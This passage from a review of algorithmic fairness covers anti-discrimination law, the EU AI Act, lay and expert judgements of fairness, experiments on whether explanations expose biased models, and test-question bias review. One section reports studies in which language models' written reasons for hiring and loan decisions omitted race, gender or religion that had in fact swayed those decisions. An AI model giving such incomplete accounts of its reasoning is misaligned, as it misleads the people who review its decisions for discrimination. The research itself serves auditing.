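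How the law treats criminal records depends heavily on who interprets it. A court once found it discriminatory for a consultancy firm to screen out candidates with convictions, and from 2012 the EEOC had guidance on how employers should handle such records. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw that guidance (Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The Office of Legal Counsel had objected to similar advice on constitutional grounds, not because of new evidence about how people with convictions behave at work. People who want the law to decide have to accept that its answer can change with the government, even if the facts about an input stay the same.

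### Objective justification in European law

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a decision uses the protected attribute or is made because of it, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A decision-maker can objectively justify indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. National courts apply this comparison of means and ends, called a proportionality test, and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the relevant directive.

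That Court dealt with a crude form of fraud profiling by neighbourhood in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). To prevent tampering, an electricity company had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on pylons, at least six metres up, while it put meters elsewhere at about eye level. Residents of the district could not read their own meters, even if they had never tampered with them.

The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But the company had to prove that tampering was a problem in the district, and could not just call it common knowledge. The Bulgarian court then had to check whether other methods would work equally well. Even if none did, it had to weigh the benefit of the high meters against the insult to everybody who lived there. The company's engineers could give evidence on tampering and on other kinds of meter, but they had no special knowledge of how much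 stigma a neighbourhood should put up with.

The weakness of the European system is its incomplete coverage. Regoli and colleagues list four EU directives, each limited to certain attributes and areas of life. The directives on goods and services cover race, ethnic origin and gender. The one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. These directives don't make clear whether a European lender may use a model that marks down young applicants, though national law may.

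### A postcode in a fraud check

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants and enough inspectors for 1,000 home visits. One district has 2,000 claimants, 60% of them with a migration background, and 6% of claims there are fraudulent. Among the other 8,000 claimants, 15% have a migration background and 3% of claims are fraudulent. The office could use the postcode and make all its visits in the first district. It could instead visit people who submitted incomplete paperwork, or choose at random. In this invented example, the results are as follows:

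| Basis for visits | Frauds found | Visited, migration background | Visited, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 60 | 25% | 5% |
| Incomplete paperwork | 55 | 12% | 9% |
| Random choice | 36 | 10% | 10% |

Experts have to supply most of the information in this table. A fraud investigator can explain why incomplete paperwork is a useful sign of fraud. An office that has always searched one district hardest will have found the most fraud there, so the 6% rate may be misleading, and a statistician can check it. The investigator may also know of a fourth method that nobody has tried.

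Once the judge accepts the figures, the first two parts of the test are easy. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, and the postcode helps, because it finds 60 cases where random visits find 36. Necessity is harder, because using paperwork instead of the postcode finds five fewer cases. If both methods are equally accurate for each group, the postcode also moves about 290 fruitless visits from other households to those with a migration background. The judge has to decide whether catching five more frauds justifies that. The investigator can say how much money five frauds cost, but can't tell from experience of fraud how much unequal suspicion a group should bear to recover it.

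The outcome also depends on the standard the judge applies. In *CHEZ*, the Court allowed that the most effective method might still be disproportionate. Under the American opinion's reading of Title VII, the claimants would probably lose, because the postcode has a rational purpose and the alternative finds fewer frauds.

In practice, evidence and judgement are harder to separate, because whoever chooses the alternatives to test strongly influences the verdict. If the office's expert had compared the postcode only with random visits, the postcode would have looked much more necessary.

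### Articles 10 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Courts usually examine a practice after it has harmed someone. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply beforehand to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. To check for bias, developers may in exceptional cases process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards. This helps because a firm without data on a protected attribute can't properly measure its model's dependence on it. But Article 10 doesn't list acceptable correlations. It refers developers to discrimination law, so they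 have to predict what a court would consider justified.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This is mainly oversight of individual decisions, which does not change how the model makes them.

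Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, examine whether such oversight would make decisions fairer. They identify three hopes for it: that people will correct bias, someone will be accountable, and decisions will reflect individual circumstances. They conclude that the Act only partially supports these hopes. For example, it divides duties awkwardly between the developer and the organisation that uses the system, and has no provisions on how long oversight should last. The binding part of the Act never defines fairness. An overseer who notices that a model favours full-time workers would find no guidance in Article 14 on whether to object. European researchers have tested experimentally whether overseers correct discrimination.

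Neither article yet binds the lenders and employers discussed here. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in 2028. The amending regulation also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so firms have some added freedom to check for discrimination before they are required to.

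### What lay people choose

Some who doubt the authority of experts would give the people affected a more direct say. In *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) argue that fairness depends too much on context and culture for a metric to capture it. They suggest showing stakeholders a system's reasoning and letting them decide whether it is fair. This resembles Heidrich and colleagues' proposal, except that a stakeholder could be an applicant as well as a loan officer.

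Surveys suggest that lay people judge inputs in a fairly orderly way. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about inputs to a tool that predicts reoffending, such as a defendant's criminal history or that of friends and family. They asked about eight properties of each input, including its relevance, its reliability and whether the defendant had chosen it. A person's answers predicted with more than 85% accuracy whether that person would call the input fair.

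The respondents still disagreed considerably about which inputs were fair, partly because they held different beliefs about the inputs' properties. Some of those beliefs are factual. Two people may agree that a court should ignore irrelevant information but disagree about whether a defendant's friends are relevant, and evidence could narrow that disagreement. Evidence would help less if they agreed that friends predict reoffending but disagreed about whether people should be held accountable for their choice of friends.

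Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave lay people the choices that developers usually make. They recruited 30 people in Britain without AI training and showed each a model trained on the German Credit data. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the inputs on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, picked a fairness metric for each, and set the largest deviation they would tolerate. They could also invent their own metrics. The main analysis covers 26 people.

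Developers who use these data often protect only age, gender and being a foreign worker. Luo and colleagues' participants each chose about six inputs to protect, and each of the 20 inputs except the loan amount had at least one supporter. The most common choices were gender and foreign worker status, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. But 15 people also wanted protection for whether the applicant had a telephone, 12 for the number of dependants and 10 for the purpose of the loan. One participant objected to prejudging people's choices about what to borrow for, a concern that a list of legally protected attributes would not have revealed.

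Nobody chose demographic parity, the usual metric of people who want every dependence removed. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, in 31 of 128 pairings of an input with a metric. In this study, it meant that changing one input while keeping the others the same did not change the decision. In another 28 pairings, participants defined their own metric, usually by combining existing ones. Twenty people used different metrics for different inputs. Participants set strict limits. For example, their limit for counterfactual fairness by age averaged 6%, while developers often accept gaps of 10% or 20%.

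These results are good evidence that developers' standard choices don't represent what everyone wants, but much weaker evidence of what the public wants instead, because all but one of the recruits had a university degree and 27 were aged 40 or under. Luo and colleagues also left out four people who cared only about whether applicants could afford the loan, because that view concerned how to build the model rather than how to judge its results. The Italian loan officers held much the same view, so the analysis probably overstates how much lay people and lenders disagree.

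The participants' preference for counterfactual fairness also creates a practical problem, because any model without the age column passes this test, even if it relies on proxies for age. The test would therefore miss the kind of dependence that is hardest to find. Even if participants have a right to decide what is fair, they may still need someone to explain what a test detects.

### Commissions that rule on one variable at a time

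When twenty-six people have different lists, a bank still lacks an answer. A vote could produce one, but it wouldn't come with reasons, and small groups could lose every time. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, uses deliberation instead. It takes a concrete question from an organisation's practice, brings together a commission of people with different backgrounds, such as law, ethics and the field concerned, and publishes their advice with the reasons.

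In its first case, in 2022, a company that lets customers pay after delivery asked whether its model could use the type of SIM card in a customer's phone to predict who wouldn't pay. The commission advised against it because the type of card was probably a proxy for sensitive characteristics, and using it could shut vulnerable groups out of the service.

In 2023 another commission examined how the city of Rotterdam had selected welfare recipients for re-examination. It reviewed variables the city had used between 2017 and 2021 and gave reasons for judging which were suitable. It also held that officials may use more variables when they visit people to help them claim what they are due than when they visit because they suspect fraud. A model's explanation would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer who saw only the explanation could not have made that distinction.

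When a commission publishes its reasons, other organisations can reuse its judgement and critics can challenge it, much as lawyers do with precedents. Algorithm Audit calls the collected judgements "algoprudence". The commissions have no legal power, so organisations can ignore their advice. They also resemble expert review more than the word "public" suggests, because the organisers choose the members and most people affected never take part.

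### Delay and missing facts

Defenders of expert review can answer that courts act too late. Duke Power introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect in 1965, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 1971. The Bulgarian company raised its meters in 1999 and 2000, about 15 years before the European ruling. A lender may retrain its model many times in that time. Applicants also have to suspect discrimination before they can sue, and someone rejected by a model rarely learns how it treated others.

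Official data can help claimants, but the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the reports on employees' sex and race that large employers have filed since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency calls the data unnecessary for enforcement and burdensome to collect. A loan officer who reviews a model before the bank uses it can object without a lawsuit, but that objection changes one model at most, while a ruling can change what a whole industry does.

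Lay people and judges also depend on experts for the facts. The loans in Luo and colleagues' study date from the 1970s, when many West German households had no telephone, so having one may well have indicated something about a borrower's means. One participant called the telephone input "nonsense", which is understandable today. Someone who remembered lending in those years could have explained the context, and the participants could then have decided whether the input was fair to use. Someone who knew the bank's forms might also have warned them that "gender", which 21 of them chose to protect, counts some single men as women.

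## Can a reviewer see the dependence?

A loan officer can object to a model's dependence on sex only if she notices it. The case for expert review therefore assumes that explanations reveal the correlations experts are supposed to judge. Several research groups have tested this by showing people a model with a known bias and checking whether explanations helped them find it. Explanations generally helped when the model used the protected attribute itself, because its name appeared in the explanation, but they helped much less when the model used a proxy.

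### What an attribution leaves out

Whether an input makes the model depend on sex turns on who has that input as well as on its effect on the score, and a feature attribution covers only the effect. In a simple model that adds up its inputs, the contribution of one yes-or-no input to the gap between women's and men's average scores is

contribution to the gap = effect on the score × (share of women with the input − share of men with it).

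Suppose a lender's model takes 0.10 off the score of anyone who attended a women's college and 0.20 off the score of anyone who is borrowing to consolidate debts:

| Input | Effect on the score | Women with it | Men with it | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's college | −0.10 | 30% | 0% | −0.03 |
| Debt consolidation | −0.20 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An explanation shows only the first column of numbers, so a reviewer would probably worry more about debt consolidation, which adds nothing to the gap. To find the real problem, she has to fill in the next two columns from her own knowledge.

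A reviewer who recognises the college's name can easily see the dependence here. It is much harder to see when the link is only statistical and runs through many inputs. Cornacchia and colleagues, for example, removed the obvious proxies and could still infer gender fairly well from the six remaining columns, though no single entry in an explanation would have looked suspicious.

### Gender and a women's college

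Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations directly in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took about 14,000 small loans from the American lending site Prosper. The data don't include gender, so they assigned one to each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then assigned each borrower a college from a group with similar national rankings that included some women's colleges. One model used gender, while another used the college instead.

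They recruited 369 Americans online, none of them chosen for experience in lending, and dropped 19 who failed attention checks, which left 350. Each participant saw ten applications with the model's predictions and judged whether each borrower would repay on time. Of the 350, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. Both models were simple enough for these charts to be exact, so inaccurate explanations can't account for anything participants missed.

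The model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. A difference of one applicant is far too small to reveal a bias, and participants in the college version didn't see anyone's gender. Participants therefore had to rely mainly on the chart to learn about the model's bias.

The table shows how the answers of people who saw explanations differed from those of people who did not:

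| | Model using gender | Model using college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as fair across genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women they expected to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men they expected to repay | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |

Explanations exposed the use of gender but not of the college. They also made decisions about women harsher in both versions, even though people who saw gender in the chart rated the model as less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction, and some participants' comments support this. One participant justified a prediction of late payment by writing that the applicant, who had attended a women's college, "didn't go to a good college".

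Explanations also raised participants' accuracy, by about 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the college model. However, the researchers had built the data so that gender predicted repayment. Anyone who counted being female against an applicant would therefore score slightly higher, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgement about loans.

After the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the four-fifths threshold. Some participants in the college version also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got a general warning about proxies that used postcodes and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applications.

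Among people who also had explanations, the chart of colleges raised the share of women they expected to repay by 10 points and lowered their rating of the model's fairness by 0.66. Among people without explanations, the chart lowered the fairness rating but did not significantly change decisions. Knowing that a college is a proxy seems most useful to people who can also see how much the model relied on it.

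But this improvement only made up for the harm that explanations had done in the first round. People with both explanations and the chart treated men and women no more equally than people who had neither. Every participant also got some disclosure before the second round and had just answered questions about gender and fairness, which may account for part of the improvement. Disclosure did not work on everyone. Some participants couldn't remember which colleges were for women, and one wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

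A bank could act on this result cheaply by printing each input's correlation with sex next to its contribution. It would need data on applicants' sex, which many lenders lack. It would also need a check on combinations of inputs, such as Ferrara's test of whether a second model can predict each person's group from the explanations.

### Highlighted words

Noticing bias is useful only if people then correct the right decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 lay people, who read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. A model gave a recommendation for each biography, and participants earned five pence for every correct answer. The model was wrong six times, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.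 Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies, but the researchers picked biographies on which the two agreed, so everyone saw the same recommendations with the same six mistakes.

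People who saw gendered words rated the model's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. Their rejection rate for the model's recommendations was also 4.5 percentage points higher, according to a University of Texas summary (Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*). That is about two extra rejections for every three people. These rejections were no more accurate than the others. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant.

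The gendered highlights made errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap fell to 9.7 points because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related highlights, the gap grew. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that people shifted the errors between groups without getting better at finding them.

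A reviewer who relied on the highlighted words would approve the model whose words were job-related and reject the other, although both made identical mistakes on these biographies. In the experiment, the job-related words reassured people about recommendations that were no better. The researchers chose biographies with stereotyped errors, so the experiment doesn't show that the two models are equally biased in general.

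FairCaipi's users are meant to react to explanations in a similar way, by objecting when sex has contributed to a decision. Schoeffer's participants did that without difficulty, but they couldn't tell which decisions the bias had made wrong, and the highlights didn't help them do so.

### More detail and less suspicion

The explanations in the two experiments described so far at least showed inputs that the model had used. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) examined what happens when people get accurate information that has no bearing on fairness. They wrote a model that predicted Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of the 20,000 candidates in their data, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%.

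Eighty-three people judged eight candidates each, in three groups:

- The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it.
- The second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The third saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others on every input, and the true exam results of three similar candidates.

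The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also reported more trust in the model than the first group. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. Nobody identified the whole rule that drove the predictions, and only three people, one in each group, identified part of it, for example by naming race together with family income.

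This is weaker evidence against feature attribution than it may seem, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out any measure of how much each input mattered. A SHAP chart would have shown that only race and gender mattered, and Goyal's results suggest that many people would have noticed. The groups were also small, and their ratings of the model's gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The experiment is better evidence that a developer who controls what the reviewer sees can make a crude rule hard to find without saying anything false.

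One participant was a law student, the closest the study had to a domain expert. The student called the model unfair because test scores, grades and class rank don't determine who passes, and added that class rank and the school's ranking were probably the best indicators. The model used none of these. The student's knowledge of the field had helped them form a sensible but wrong account of how the model worked.

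Making explanations easier to read doesn't necessarily help either. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech in online comments. They measured racial bias in each comment's result by replacing the words for one racial group with words for another and recording how much the model's output changed. Six people then examined 48 comments with several kinds of explanation, and rated how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the model seemed to rely on race. If a kind of explanation was useful, the ratings of reliance on race should correlate with the measured bias.

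Three of the six methods give the clearest contrast:

| Method | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) | Correlation with measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (estimates each word's effect from the model's sensitivity to small changes) | 3.18 | 0.12 |
| Occlusion (removes each word and records the change) | 2.92 | 0.43 |
| Attention (shows how much weight the network put on each word) | 2.26 | 0.40 |

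The method that people found easiest to interpret barely helped them, and the one they found hardest helped almost as much as any other. There were six raters and 48 comments, so some of this difference could be due to chance. The gradient explanations did contain useful information, though. When a program read off the numbers they gave to words that referred to race, those numbers correlated with measured bias at 0.49 for one model and 0.32 for another.

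So a program made better use of these explanations than people did, but it needed a list of racial terms to look for and would have missed a proxy that wasn't on the list. Wang and colleagues also found that explanations were unreliable for picking the fairest of several models, which a bank might well want a review to do before using a model.

All these experiments used honest explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, reports that developers can also produce explanations that hide a dependence. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation computed after the fact can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

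### The reasons that language models write

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary prose before giving a decision, which researchers call a chain of thought. A loan officer can read this without learning what a SHAP value is, but it may not match what produced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that didn't. Incomplete explanations are the bigger problem for an expert looking for discrimination, who can question a bad reason only if it is stated.

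Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or gender, then had language models screen them. They instructed every model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, this nearly eliminated differences in interview rates between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

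Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had another language model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of those cases.

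Karvonen and Marks also tried a proxy much like Goyal's. They removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and two mostly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. To check whether the models were responding to race or to the colleges themselves, Karvonen and Marks located the direction in the models' internal numbers that distinguished Black from white people in an unrelated set of texts, and neutralised it. The preference mostly disappeared, which is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

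In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated influences. Their program has a language model read 30 applications and suggest characteristics that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one with the characteristic and one without, and compares the decisions. An influence counts as unstated if it is statistically significant and the reasoning given for the decision cites the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Citing a characteristic to dismiss it still counts as stating it.

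All seven models tested on hiring, loans and university admissions showed unstated influences on their decisions. Most of these influences shifted approval rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. Every unstated gender effect favoured women, and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

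One pair of these loan decisions shows why expertise might not help. The two applications differed by a single sentence about religion. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved it. Either argument would look normal to a loan officer, so she could see the dependence on religion only by comparing the two versions.

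Some models state much more than others. One characteristic related to race was mentioned in 6% of GPT-4.1's responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. Grok's responses often added that such details were irrelevant to lending. This gives a reviewer more information, but a response can call a detail irrelevant even when it influenced the decision. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may state more or less.

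The search also turned up influences that nobody had thought to test. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favored applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to decide whether such influences are improper. A loan officer could say whether people with weak English default more often or whether the model is marking down immigrants for no good reason. Expert review is meant to answer such questions, but here a program had to find the influences first. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that domain experts could also propose characteristics to test, since the program finds only the influences it tests for.

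*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Each application came from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each with figures from a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, and left the applicant's own finances unchanged. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the Hispanic-neighbourhood figures and 34.0% with the white-neighbourhood figures.

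The models had to pick their reasons from nine standard codes that American lenders use, such as debt-to-income ratio, collateral and "other". No code refers to the neighbourhood's population, so the models could not have disclosed its influence. The omission is due to the form as much as to the models. Banks use the same form, so a reviewer who audited only the codes could not see that influence in a bank's decisions either.

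Agarwal and colleagues did find a difference when they compared the codes in pairs. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama gave an average of 2.46 reasons, against 2.27 for the matched versions. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost equal rates, yet it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons. This matters because applicants use the reasons to learn what to fix before they apply again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently reduce these differences and sometimes increased them.

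Popoola and Sheppard propose a standard that would catch Mistral's behaviour. They require that people who are alike in every relevant input get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. An auditor who compared only approval rates would miss a difference in explanations. To apply the standard, someone must first decide which inputs are relevant, and the four views differ on that judgement.

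*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, on the other side, that language models' explanations of their answers help predict what they will do in other cases. This may be true on average, but an auditor could still miss discrimination, because explanations can be a good guide to most decisions while omitting race from the few that depend on it. The paper includes a possible example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers made her Black and divorced but kept her occupation the same, the model predicted the opposite. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the researchers changed both details at once, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

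### Would experts see more?

Defenders of expert review can reply that these experiments mostly tested the wrong people. Goyal, Schoeffer and Correll all recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in paid studies. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not financial experts and call for research on whether expertise changes the results.

The reply is strongest for proxies that people in a field would recognise. One of Goyal's participants hesitated over an application because they thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and could not tell from the chart whether the model was using that fact. A college recruiter would have known that Bryn Mawr is a women's college. A loan officer may know which local employers hire mostly women, or who lives in which part of town. Much of what Goyal's participants lacked was knowledge of this kind.

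The case for domain experts is weaker for the other failures. Knowing about loans doesn't help anyone see a link to sex that runs through six innocuous inputs, or a factor that a language model has left out of its reasons. Many of Goyal's participants who recognised that the model used gender still followed it, and not because they lacked information about lending. The Italian loan officers who misunderstood the term "sensitive feature" are also some reason for doubt.

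An experiment could settle most of this. A bank would build four versions of a lending model from its own records. The first would use sex directly, the second would use a proxy that the bank's loan officers might know, the third would depend on sex through many ordinary inputs, and the fourth would not depend on sex. The researchers would give each version to both loan officers and lay people, and randomly assign each reviewer to see no explanation, an explanation, or an explanation that also gave each input's correlation with sex. Reviewers would then name the inputs, if any, through which they thought the model depended on sex.

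The experiment needs a version without any dependence, because otherwise a reviewer who suspected every input would get full marks. If 30% of lay people and 60% of loan officers could find the proxy, about 40 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If officers with explanations found the proxy much more often than lay people did, without raising more false alarms, the premise of expert review would hold for proxies of that kind. If the added correlations helped lay people just as much, the bank would mainly need to show reviewers better statistics. If officers missed the dependence that ran through many inputs, which seems likely, a statistical test would have to find it before any expert could judge it.

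## Do experts judge accurately and agree? The record of test-question review

Organisations that write exams have used expert review for decades. A statistical check flags questions on which one group does worse than another group of equal ability, and a panel of experts then decides whether each question is biased or measures a real part of the skill. Many reviewers of models failed to find suspicious dependences, but exam panels are told which questions to examine. Their record is therefore evidence on whether experts judge a dependence correctly once it is pointed out, and whether they agree with one another.

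### Differential item functioning

Test developers say a question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when it is harder for one group than for another among people of equal overall ability. *Differential Item Functioning* explains that a question must show DIF to count as biased, but that DIF alone doesn't prove bias, because the question may measure a second skill that belongs in the test. For example, an arithmetic problem told in long sentences may be harder for pupils who are still learning English. Whether that is bias depends on whether the test is meant to measure reading.

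To compare people of equal ability, developers usually group candidates by their total scores. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black candidates take a licensing exam for insurance agents, and these are their results on two of its questions:

| | White candidates correct | Black candidates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, high scorers | 630 of 700 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Question 1, low scorers | 120 of 300 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
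| Question 1, everyone | 75% | 55% |
| Question 2, high scorers | 630 of 700 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Question 2, low scorers | 240 of 300 (80%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |
| Question 2, everyone | 87% | 73% |

Question 1 has the larger overall gap, 20 points compared with 14 for question 2. But Black and white candidates with similar total scores did equally well on question 1, so it shows no DIF. On question 2, Black candidates did 10 points worse than white candidates in the same score band.

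The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio, α. (The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.) The formula is

α = Σ (white right × Black wrong / band total) ÷ Σ (white wrong × Black right / band total).

For question 2 this gives

α = (630 × 60 / 1,000 + 240 × 210 / 1,000) ÷ (70 × 240 / 1,000 + 60 × 490 / 1,000) = 88.2 / 46.2 = 1.91.

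On question 2, White candidates' odds of answering correctly were almost twice those of Black candidates with similar scores. On question 1, the odds were equal, so the odds ratio, α, is 1. Developers often convert α to a scale of difficulty by calculating −2.35 × ln α, which is −1.52 for question 2. Under the usual rules, they flag a question if this number is at least 1 or at most −1 and the difference is statistically significant.

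The total score serves here as an explanatory attribute, so the method ignores whatever part of the gap it accounts for.

### The Golden Rule settlement

The best-known attempt to do without both that adjustment and expert judgement came out of a lawsuit. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company of Illinois sued the state's insurance director and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which wrote the state's licensing exam for insurance agents. Golden Rule and five individuals who joined the suit argued that the exam was unrelated to the job and unfairly excluded Black applicants. The parties settled in November 1984, before a trial. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reports that ETS paid no damages and admitted no fault.

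The settlement required ETS to publish results by race. In the first published results, for 1985, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam, while 74% and 41% passed the accident and health exam.

The settlement, which ran for seven years, also changed how ETS chose questions. Within each topic, ETS had to start with questions that met two conditions: at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered correctly, and the Black and white rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points, with some allowance for sampling error. It had to use the questions with the smallest gap first, and could use questions that didn't meet the conditions only when the preferred ones ran out.

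Nobody had to decide whether a question was biased, and Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt defend this as a strength in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (1989). Shapiro had advised Golden Rule, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it. They argue that if several questions test the same material equally well, fairness requires using the one with the smallest gap, whatever caused the gap. They also doubt that experts could find the causes, writing that linguists, insurance practitioners and test developers might all read a question with a large gap and see nothing in its content, format or wording to explain it.

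But questions with equal content may not test it equally well. In the table, the settlement's rule would put question 2 ahead of question 1, although question 2 is the one that shows DIF. Question 1 also measures knowledge of the subject much better, since high scorers beat low scorers on it by 50 points and on question 2 by only 10. When two groups differ in average knowledge, for whatever reason, the questions that measure knowledge best tend to have the largest raw gaps. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the settlement's procedure to questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, and concluded that it was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

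That damage did not appear on the insurance exam itself. Shapiro and colleagues found that the questions correlated with candidates' total scores about as strongly as before, and they say that ETS agreed. The benefit is harder to judge. Black candidates' pass rates rose significantly between 1985 and 1987, after an adjustment for education, while white candidates' rates hardly changed. But different people took the exam in those years, and the average gap per question did not fall steadily. It ranged from 8.5 to 13.3 points on six versions of the life insurance exam from before the settlement, was still about 10 on two versions built under the settlement, and was 6.8 on a later one. Shapiro and colleagues blame a shortage of usable questions and ETS's habit of putting its older criteria first.

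ETS also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than a comparison of years. In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) built some test forms to maximise the gap between Black and white candidates' average scores and others to minimise it. They gave these forms, along with forms built in the ordinary way, to random samples of candidates. They found that choosing questions by their gaps could reduce the difference in scores without changing the average difficulty, but that it altered the mix of easy and hard questions.

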